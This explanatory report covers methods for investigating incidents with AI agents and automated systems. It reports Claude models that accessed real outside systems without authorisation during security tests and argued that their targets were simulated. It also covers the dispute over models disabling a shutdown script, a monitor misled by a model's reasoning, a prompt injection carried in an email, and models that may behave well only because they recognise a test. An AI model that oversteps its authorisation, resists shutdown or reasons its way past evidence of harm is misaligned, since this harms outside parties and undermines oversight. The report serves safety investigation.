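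The framework's main categories don't obviously cover faults in the hardware or serving software that runs the model, such as a faulty chip or Anthropic's three serving bugs of 2025. Its four kinds of system factor are data and feedback, learning methods, system prompts and harness. Ezell and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive and that investigators should be able to add to it. For these faults, the most useful addition would be a record of which server handled each request and which version of the serving software it was running.

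Records can also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins. The logs can contain private conversations and trade secrets, so whether outsiders should see them is a separate question.

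### What carries over from machines

Swaps, ablations and comparisons between users follow the logic investigators apply to robots, but several features of AI agents make the results harder to interpret.

No engineer wrote a requirement for each weight, so reviewers cannot check the weights line by line as they would check the code that turns the warehouse robot. They can only compare the model's behaviour with a written standard. OpenAI's standard, the Model Spec, discouraged sycophancy before the April update. The updated model therefore violated the standard while doing what its rewards favoured, and a programmer cannot correct such a fault by editing one line.

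Serving software also usually picks tokens partly at random, so one rerun is weak evidence. Suppose the office agent deletes the invoices in 6 of 20 reruns with a certain instruction and in 1 of 20 without it. If the instruction made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The same proportions in 100 reruns with the instruction and 100 without it would be strong evidence that the instruction matters. Huang and colleagues avoided this randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token, but an agent with that setting may not behave as it did in the incident.

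Even without random choice, a replay may not match the original run exactly. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations. A website may have changed since the incident, and an agent that has already deleted the invoices won't find them on the server during the replay. Investigators need the original settings and model version, and a copy of the tools and files as they were before the incident.

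A hosted model can change without the user knowing. A warehouse owner can leave the robot's software unchanged until the investigation is over, but the developer of a hosted model can replace it overnight. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. During Anthropic's routing fault, two users who chose the same model at the same moment could be using differently configured servers. Investigators therefore can't identify what was running from the date of an incident and the model's name alone.

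An agent's prompt also mixes input with specification. The warehouse robot's program keeps distance readings separate from the turning rule, so a reading cannot rewrite the rule. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the rules priority, but a sentence in an email can still act as a new rule, as in EchoLeak. Deleting the email and rerunning the agent would show that the sentence affected what the agent did, but not whether the agent had a false belief about who wrote it or a disposition to obey it anyway.

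## How can a misled agent be told from a misaligned one?

An agent that obeys a malicious email because it is wrong about who sent it may need only clearer labels on incoming text, but one that tends to obey any instruction it reads would need retraining. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean a learned tendency to act against what developers or users intend. A misled agent acts on false information and would have behaved acceptably if it had known the truth. The obvious test is to give the agent the correct information and see whether its behavior changes. In 2026 Anthropic ran several versions of this test on its own models and reversed much of its first diagnosis within six weeks.

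### Anthropic's two diagnoses

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to find hidden data on a practice network. Their instructions described the network as a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outside organisations.

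On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had read that there was no internet access, so Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal.

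Some details in the July account did not fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but carried on in all four runs of its incident. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Only an unreleased research model stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic thought this might mean more advanced models behaved better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents.

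Critics objected at the time that reading a model's reasoning could not establish what it believed. They suspected that models adopt whatever belief lets them finish a task. They also noted that the three models had faced three different exercises, so the comparison was weak evidence of which was better aligned. They suggested tests such as adding a remark to a model's reasoning that its surroundings looked real, to see whether the model stopped, and having several models continue the same transcript. Other readers were more reassured because one model had stopped by itself.

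By 9 September Anthropic had done both experiments, and it now reported two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic regretted having drawn firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from nothing more than their own statements. It had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and had agreed to an independent inquiry by the evaluation organisation METR.

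The open connection is a cause whether the models were misled or misaligned. The diagnosis depends on whether they would have behaved acceptably if they had known about it.

### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Anthropic examined this reasoning for Mythos 5's run of 1,881 actions. Mythos 5 described what its tools returned as part of a simulation for 72% of actions, expressed no view either way for 27%, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1%. An investigator who took this reasoning at face value would conclude that the false instructions had misled the model.

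Anthropic then showed each tool output by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked them whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise evidence that the system was real, but it hardly ever did so during the run.

The gap does not prove bias, because the copies answered a direct question, whereas the 1% counts only remarks that Mythos 5 made unprompted. The copies also saw the outputs without the earlier statement that there was no internet access, and a careful reader would give that statement some weight.

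Bayes' rule shows roughly how much weight is reasonable. Suppose the statement made an agent 99% sure that the internet was simulated, and each later sign that it was real was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as on a simulated one. Ten independent signs should then have raised the agent's probability that the internet was real from 1% to 91%. In practice, the signs are not fully independent, because a good simulation would imitate many of them together, but they should still have raised the estimate.

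The research model investigated more seriously whether the internet was real. It wrote about 50,000 tokens while testing this, and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It judged 31% of the evidence from this period to be real, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time judged 66% to be real. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

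Models do not write out everything that affects their behaviour, and a justification in the chain of thought may be an excuse for a step the model would have taken anyway. The reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Human investigators who begin with the reasoning could be misled in the same way, so it is safer to study the actions first.

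### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can also cut off a copy of the transcript at any point, insert a question and collect the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, nearly nine in ten answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the share had dropped to about 15%, and it later approached zero. Under Bayes' rule, the share should have risen, because signs of the real internet kept accumulating.

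During long runs, the harness replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging real effects jumped to about 40%. Nothing else had changed at that moment, so Mythos 5's accumulated text was probably influencing its answers. But the share had fallen to almost zero after the first compaction, so shortening the transcript does not reliably remove the bias.

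The answers also depended on who Mythos 5 was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question described the reply as a private note that the operators would not see. When it admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% at most.

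Even an honest estimate of a 5% risk of serious harm would not have justified going ahead. A demolition crew does not start work if it thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is inside the building. An investigator can identify recklessness without settling what the model believed, if the model acknowledged some risk of serious harm.

Follow-up answers are hard to interpret because they change with the wording of the question. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation in 75% of its answers. When Anthropic asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover this. The question may have pointed the model to something it had overlooked, or the model may have agreed with what the question implied, as sycophantic models do.

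### Editing the transcript

Resampling means restarting a model many times from the same point in a recorded run to see how often it takes the same action. If investigators edit the transcript first, this becomes a counterfactual test, like replacing a false distance in a robot's log. Resampling doesn't depend on the model's honesty, because investigators can count its actions instead of its statements. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tool results.

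Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before the model committed to its plan, and at other points near harmful actions. It restarted Opus 4.7 around the model's contact with the real company.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Remarks that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but steps out of bounds stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | The original harmful route fell to 0%, but 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
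| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, immediately before the next action | 90% of runs stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% of runs stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Runs that acted on the real target went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | The share fell to 23%, and almost all of those runs only read data |
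| Opus 4.7 | A direct instruction not to access the target | The share fell to 0% |

If false information had been the whole problem, Mythos 5 should have become more cautious as the signs that the situation was real grew stronger. It kept acting the same way even though its reasoning changed. Information still mattered, since the flat statement closed off the original route completely. But Mythos 5 needed near certainty before it held back, which is far too high a threshold when a mistake could harm strangers.

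Opus 4.7, by contrast, already described the company as real, so more proof that it was real made no difference. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the practice network and the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. It questioned the system's ownership or its own permission in only 1.5% of replays of the key moments. A notice about permission corrected the assumption in most runs. Opus 4.7 was misled about authorisation, but also careless, because it attacked a system it considered real without checking that it was allowed to.

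The fading effect of the scope reminder suggests that a model's own recent actions can influence it more than an instruction does. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and observed it in all three incidents it studied closely. When one turn separated the reminder from the next action, 55% of runs stopped. With two turns, 45% stopped, and without a reminder, none did. A warning at the start of a long task may therefore give much less protection than a short test would suggest.

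The exercises also pushed the models to continue. The research model's task was impossible because its assigned target had shut down automatically. Anthropic edited the instructions to offer a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, then restarted the model from the point where it discovered the shutdown. The model gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times during its incident, but a fault in the harness prevented it. In both cases, a working exit might have avoided the harm without any change to the model.

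Invented tool results in an edited replay may be less convincing than real ones. A model that starts in the middle of a transcript may also continue in the same direction simply because of its earlier actions there. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results and could not check every classification by hand. It trusts comparisons between edited and unedited versions more than the absolute percentages, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both versions.

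### Giving other models the same transcript

Investigators can also run a kind of swap test, keeping a transcript fixed and changing the model. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, the lowest rate among the nine Claude models tested. Opus 4.8 held back about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did so every time. Every model read the same false statement about the internet, so that statement cannot explain the differences between them.

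The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5, because Anthropic chose this transcript for Mythos 5's bad behavior in it. Opus 4.7 likewise did worst on its own transcript. Newer models generally did better, with exceptions such as Opus 5, which almost never held back on the research model's transcript. A model that continues another model's text for a single turn may also behave differently in a run of its own.

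Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that the models started from scratch. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for a later version, Mythos 5.1. Starting from scratch avoids the problem of the chosen transcript but creates another, because in every harmful run the model had written, this time correctly, that its surroundings or the people in them were fake. The automated auditor that ran the exercises was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use.

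### Looking inside the network

Interpretability tools examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. One of Anthropic's tools, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph that describes them. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually precede a particular word. Researchers hope such tools can reveal a doubt that the model has not written down.

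The autoencoder gave some sign of this. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The template lens found activations associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. The autoencoder can produce false statements, and the lens only scores single words. In 4% of follow-up answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases could reflect a hidden motive, but they also fairly describe the visible text, in which the model was arguing that it could continue. The tools would be more persuasive if investigators first tested them on runs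 where they knew whether the model had received true or false information.

### The dispute over shutdown

Unclear instructions can sometimes account for nearly all of a worrying result. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown program and carried on. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

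Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, instead suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. The models were told to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not clearly told which came first. When the researchers specified that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

A model driven by self-preservation would resist shutdown whatever the wording, so the result is strong evidence against that motive for those models in that setting. The original behaviour could still be harmful, because a model that reads an unclear order as permission to disable a safety control could do the same at work, where orders are often unclear. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under more explicit instructions, so ambiguity did not explain every case. In this report's terms, the original prompt had a specification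 fault, and the models may also have had a learned tendency to put the task first.

### The UK institute's replays

Clarification worked much less well on Mythos 5 in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave the model capture-the-flag exercises with internet access deliberately left open. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

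The institute was more cautious than Anthropic had been in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when the institute disclosed the incident in August, its researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". They then spent more than two months running tests to find out.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a compaction summary made just before the attack. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the model's false description had passed into its own notes. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and inserted up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let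 each replay run for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, including all 25 with 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. Because there were so few replays, the true rate with that instruction could be from about 3% to 31%.

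This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one flat statement stopped the model from taking its original route. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result and followed the model for five turns, while the institute put its clarifications in a long summary and allowed ten times as many turns. In Anthropic's replays, a scope reminder lost more than half its effect over three turns, so distance from the statement may explain part of the difference. Researchers could test this by putting the same sentence in each of the two places in the same transcript.

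The institute also studied how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. The most common was to treat a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers often keep such files. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones.

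All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had merely been confused, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they couldn't check this without access to the training process. They based their list of mistakes on answers they had already seen, so it may have missed mistakes typical of other models.

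Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they acknowledged that it would harm real people. For three of the six, the gap almost disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. An investigator who asks only one question could therefore see a contradiction that a different question would not reveal.

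In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for the newer Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models suspected this much more often. The newer models may have better intentions, or they may behave well because they recognise the test.

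When the models held back, Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but it also mostly cited obstacles, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks.

### Consistent and erratic errors

A single run cannot show whether a model tends to do something or did it by chance. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a research paper from January 2026, separates these possibilities with a standard formula from statistics. When researchers score mistakes by their squared size, the average error over many runs has two parts:

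average error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it measures consistent error. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence".

Suppose an office agent should delete 10 files. One agent always deletes 14, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 16. Another deletes 6 files half the time and 14 the other half. It deletes 10 on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16 and its average squared error is also 16. If investigators see only one run, in which the agent deleted 14 files, they need to repeat the run to tell which agent they have.

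The paper found that models' failures become more incoherent the longer the models reason and act. This makes accidents from erratic behaviour a serious concern in long tasks, alongside the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the finding describes averages over many tasks, so an investigator cannot use it to classify a particular incident.

The research model's decision to stop shows how misleading one run can be. In July Anthropic treated it as a hopeful sign, but when it later restarted the model from the same point, only 5.5% of replays stopped within ten actions. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which was the case.

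How consistent a model looks also depends on where its runs start. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs at the UK institute. When restarted from just before its most serious attack, with 16 clarifications, it continued every time, though its path to that point may have depended on chance.

Consistent mistakes don't always indicate misalignment, because an agent that reads the same false statement at the start of every run may make the same mistake every time, however well its developers trained it. To tell which explanation is right, investigators have to correct the statement and count again, as Anthropic and the institute did. The formula also needs a right answer to measure from, and people may first have to agree on what the agent should have done.

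### The search for a cause in training

If Mythos 5 had a learned tendency, its training should contain a cause. Anthropic looked and found no single cause, but it did find mild forms of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. A typical example was the argument that breaking a rule did not matter because the tests would not check for it. The share of Mythos 5's training episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in this stage to 2.0% late, so the rewards did not appear to strengthen it overall.

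A rarer pattern looked more like the incident. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was only simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of tasks that involved operating a computer screen, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites were simulated, but a model that trains mostly in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

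Anthropic had also omitted from Mythos 5's training exercises designed to teach the model its limits. In some of these, the task was impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get round the obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with early versions of the exercises and one without, and worried that the exercises made the model lazy. Its staff found the version without them much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version and now considers the omission a mistake.

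It tested this explanation by taking a copy of the model from the middle of training and continuing to train it with more of the exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises scored 2.8. This is better evidence than a comparison between different models, because both later versions were trained from the same copy, but the test used only one training run for each version and 12 scenarios.

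Flawed rewards may also have contributed. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit such rewards, and it carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while none of the regular models did. This shows that such training can lead a model to carry out a simulated attack, but not that flawed rewards had a similar effect on Mythos 5.

Biased reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Older Claude models had worse average scores for it (about 4.5 to 5.9) than Mythos 5, yet they did less harm in the simulated exercises. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 may have done more harm because it is more reckless, or because it is more skilled, since a model that can't carry out a harmful plan may never reach the point of justifying it. The experiment with extra exercises measured only biased reasoning,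 so it doesn't show whether the same training would have prevented the harmful actions.

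## How well can automated tools find the cause?

The UK institute's researchers spent more than two months testing explanations for one model's behaviour. Software can do part of this work much faster, by rerunning a failure many times with small changes or by reading a log and naming a likely cause. One tool for driverless cars scored above 95% in a published test, while language models that diagnosed failed AI agents scored far lower. In most of these tests, the researchers could check the results against a fault they had planted or a label a person had assigned.

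### Changing the scene, then the settings

Early tools dealt with drones. One of them, MAYDAY, traces a crash to a suspicious block of control code by using a map of how the drone's controllers depend on one another. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) note in *ROCAS* that MAYDAY cannot single out a line of code or a setting. It also relies on expert knowledge of the controllers, so it does not extend to the neural networks that driverless cars use to recognise objects.

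Their own tool, ROCAS, analyses accidents of driverless cars. In one type of accident, the open-source driving system Apollo hit a car that was moving through an intersection at 0.98 metres per second. Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary. ROCAS found this setting in four steps:

1. It rebuilt the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the vehicles.
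2. It left the software alone and made small changes to the scene until the collision no longer happened. Speeding the other car up to 1.2 metres per second was enough, so that car was the trigger.
3. It compared the messages that Apollo's modules had exchanged in the two runs, and looked for the earliest module whose messages suddenly diverged before the crash. This was the prediction module, which forecasts how other vehicles will move.
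4. It restored the original scene and changed only that module's settings. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.50 prevented the collision.

In the fourth step, the car must also drive almost as it did before, until shortly before the accident:

Σ ‖a(t) − a′(t)‖ < ε

Here a(t) is the car's state at time t in the original run, a′(t) is its state with the new settings, and ε is a small limit. Without this condition, the tool could prevent any collision by keeping the car parked.

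The third step makes the search practical. Apollo has 1,114 settings, but none of its four main modules has more than 222. A full analysis took a little over two hours on average, whereas a search through all the modules found nothing in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents from earlier research that had established their causes. The accidents fell into 12 types, but three of those types accounted for 116 of them. ROCAS found the responsible setting for ten types. In the other two, no setting could prevent the crash because the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid vehicles approaching from the side or rear. ROCAS can therefore find a wrong number in a specification but not a missing requirement.

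Even if changing a setting prevents an accident, the setting may not have been what was wrong. Another driving system, LAV, stopped suddenly in a roundabout because of a red truck ahead. Its neural network put the probability that it should brake at about 20%, and the software braked at anything above 10%. Raising the threshold let the car drive on, but fixing the network so that it didn't confuse red trucks with red lights would also have worked.

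In another case, LAV reacted to the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS suppressed the stop by raising the same threshold from 10% to 90%. A car with that setting could drive through a real red light if its network detected it with only 80% confidence. Feng and colleagues checked the new settings on 200 further cases, in which the cars completed more missions than before. But they had made those cases by slightly varying the original ones, so the check gives little assurance about other junctions. They also accept that a person has to examine how the software uses a setting to understand the accident.

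### Giving one module the right answer

ROCAS changes settings, but a module can also fail because its neural network or code is poor. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues look for such modules in the part of a driverless car that combines camera and lidar data. They start with a causal graph, based on the system's design, that shows which module feeds which. Their tool then marks every module that missed an object, reported one that wasn't there, or got an object's class, position or size wrong.

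Some of these modules may only have passed on a mistake from an earlier module. To find out, the tool replaces a module's output with the correct answer and runs the scene again. If the failure disappears, the cause lies in that module or in one that feeds it. The tool starts where branches of the graph meet, so that one replacement can rule out a whole branch, and then repeatedly halves the remaining chain. For real faults, it needed about three replacements and less than five minutes on average.

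A failure can have more than one correct explanation. In one case, the driving system Autoware missed a cyclist close to a car. A neural network failed to detect the cyclist, and a separate program that groups lidar points merged the cyclist and the car into one object. Correcting either fault would have made the cyclist visible to Autoware.

Wang and colleagues score the tool with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the named modules that were really at fault) with recall R (the share of the faulty modules that the tool named):

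F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The tool's average F1 was 95.39% on seven groups of faults that developers had reported in Autoware, while three other methods scored 75%, 67% and 47%. This F1 compares the tool's answer with whichever correct explanation it matches best, so in the cyclist's case a tool that named only the neural network would score 100%. If it had to name both faults, its recall would be 50% and its F1 67%. Averaging its scores over the two explanations would give 50%.

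The tool scored 90%, 67% and 45% under these three rules on the version of Autoware with this fault. The lower figures are therefore close to what a tool would score if it reliably found one explanation and stopped. Finding one explanation is enough to prevent the failure in the scene being tested, but an investigator who wants a complete list of defects should not rely on the 95%.

The real faults were also similar, since the car missed an obstacle in all seven groups. In three groups, the answer key includes a fault that the tool had found and developers later confirmed. These discoveries show that the tool is useful, but they make the test less independent. Wang and colleagues also planted other kinds of faults. The tool's F1 score was 97% with one planted fault and 89% with two.

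Every replacement requires knowing the correct output, which a simulator supplies automatically. On a test drive with a real car, a person on site noted what was actually there, and the tool then explained both failures, a missed pedestrian and a missed traffic cone. After a crash like Uber's in Tempe, investigators would first have to reconstruct where the pedestrian was at each moment.

### Comparing sensors during the drive

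Such a reconstruction is too slow for a car that must identify an unreliable sensor while driving. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compare the outputs of different modules, so they don't need to know the correct answer. A "diagnostic graph" links each comparison to the faults it could reveal. One of their methods then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results, as in model-based diagnosis.

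Suppose a car has a lidar, a camera and a radar, and a pedestrian steps into the road.

| Comparison | Only the lidar misses her | The lidar and camera both miss her |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar and radar | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and radar | Agree | Disagree |
| Smallest explanation | The lidar is wrong | The radar is wrong |

The method gives the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second, where the radar is the only working sensor. It can handle more faults when it has more comparisons, and Antonante and colleagues show how to calculate the number of simultaneous faults a system can always identify. They did this for Apollo's obstacle detection, with 18 comparisons and 16 possible faults.

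The guarantee depends on how reliable the comparisons are. If a comparison always fails when either output is wrong, the system can identify up to five faults. If a comparison may pass when everything it checks is wrong, as in the second case above, the number drops to three. If a comparison may miss any fault, there is no guarantee. Antonante and colleagues tested the smallest-set method under this last assumption, so the guarantee does not cover their results for it.

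Their most accurate method used probabilities instead and correctly classified 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. A much simpler rule scored 92.4%. It ranked the modules by reliability in advance and, whenever two disagreed, treated the less reliable one as faulty. The rule did better than the probabilistic method at identifying faulty modules, by 85.6% to 83.0%. High accuracy is also easier to reach when most faults are absent most of the time. The probabilistic method's recall was 67%, so it missed about a third of the faults that were present.

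Antonante and colleagues offer a second guarantee, which limits the average number of mistakes a method will make in future:

future mistakes ≤ observed mistakes + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

N is the number of possible faults, n is the number of test samples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 16 faults, 165 samples and a 5% chance, the last term adds about 1.7 mistakes to the observed average. The formula assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving. But Antonante and colleagues took theirs from ten simulated scenarios designed to be difficult, and some samples were only 0.3 seconds apart. They also split the samples randomly between training and testing, so a method could have been tested on almost the same moment it had trained on, and its accuracy on an unfamiliar road may be lower.

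### Counting which component changes its answer

A system may have no second sensor to compare with. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, instead compare each component with itself. They alter an input in a way that should not change the answer, for example by adding artificial fog to a photograph, and check whether each component still gives a consistent output. They then count how often each component breaks its rule when the system as a whole fails the test:

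contribution of a component = failed tests in which it broke its rule / all failed tests

Dividing each contribution by the total for all components should give each one's share of the failures.

Researchers applied SETA to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which one network finds signs and signals and others read them. In fog, the detection network scored 0.45, the speed-sign reader 0.30 and the signal reader 0.10. Shares should total one, but these scores add up to 0.85 and those for changes in brightness add up to 1.05, so it is safer to treat them as a ranking than as percentages.

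Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that the first component to break its rule may not be the source of the problem. Their rule for the object finder requires the boxes it draws around an object before and after the change to overlap by more than 90%. If fog shifts a box slightly, the overlap might be 91%, which passes, but the shifted box could cut off a digit. The speed-sign reader would then break its rule because of the object finder's mistake. Counting over many tests does not correct the diagnosis if fog shifts the box the same way each time.

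As a check, the researchers used SETA to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers. The estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. SETA ranked the wrong classifier last, but this is a small mistake because the bottom two truly differed by only 0.16 points. A bigger weakness of the check is that the classifiers worked separately, so it could not show whether SETA can follow an error from one component to the next.

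### Naming the responsible agent

Some AI systems divide a task among several agents, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that checks the result. If the task fails, a diagnostic tool must identify the agent at fault and the type of error from the log. An early benchmark for this kind of diagnosis, Who&When (2025), has only 184 errors because people had to read long logs to label each one.

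In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced a much larger set of 9,533 failed runs by planting errors in runs where the agents had succeeded. A language model altered one or more agents' instructions or answers, for example by putting a plausible mistake into a calculation. Kong and colleagues kept the altered run only if the task then failed, and recorded the planted errors as the correct diagnosis.

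They tested language models on both sets. The table gives some of their F1 scores, in per cent.

| Model | Right agent, planted errors | Right agent, human labels | Right agent and error type, planted errors | Right agent and error type, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on planted errors | 77 | 51 | 17 | 4 |
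| o3 | 40 | 53 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 56 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 45 | 8 | 7 |

The models were much better at finding the agent at fault than at explaining what it had done wrong. Part of the difference may come from errors in the answer key. Who&When describes each mistake in free text, and Kong and colleagues used a language model to sort the descriptions into 14 types. If that model chose the wrong type, a correct diagnosis would have been marked wrong.

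Training on planted errors more than doubled Qwen's score for finding the agent at fault in runs with planted errors, but raised its score on the human labels by only one point. Kong and colleagues also found that training beyond two rounds improved the score on planted errors but worsened it on the human labels. The model was probably learning what planted errors look like. A tool's score on planted faults therefore does not reliably predict how well it will find faults that occur naturally.

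The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are also a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. Diagnostic ability can change between versions, as when Opus 4.7 found the bug in Claude Code that Opus 4.6 had missed.

Better agreement with human labels would still not prove that a tool finds causes. Suppose one agent lists old files for deletion but fails to exclude the 2024 invoices, and a second agent deletes everything on the list. A person reading the log might label the deletion as the error because it is the first visible harm. A tool that learned from such labels would also pick the second agent and be marked correct. Investigators can test the label by correcting one step and resampling the steps that follow. Here, correcting either agent's step would save the invoices, so a label that names only one agent is incomplete.

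Planted errors have an advantage because researchers know the same run succeeded without them. But a planted error may have led another agent to make its own mistake, which the answer key would not include.

### Causes outside the list

Most of these tools would fail to find why the warehouse robot hit a rack after turning away from a worker's arm. Its sensors agreed, so a diagnostic graph would show no fault. Replacing its sensor data with correct data would change nothing, because the data were already correct. ROCAS could find the half-metre turning distance if engineers had listed it as a setting, but it could not propose a new rule, such as stopping instead of turning.

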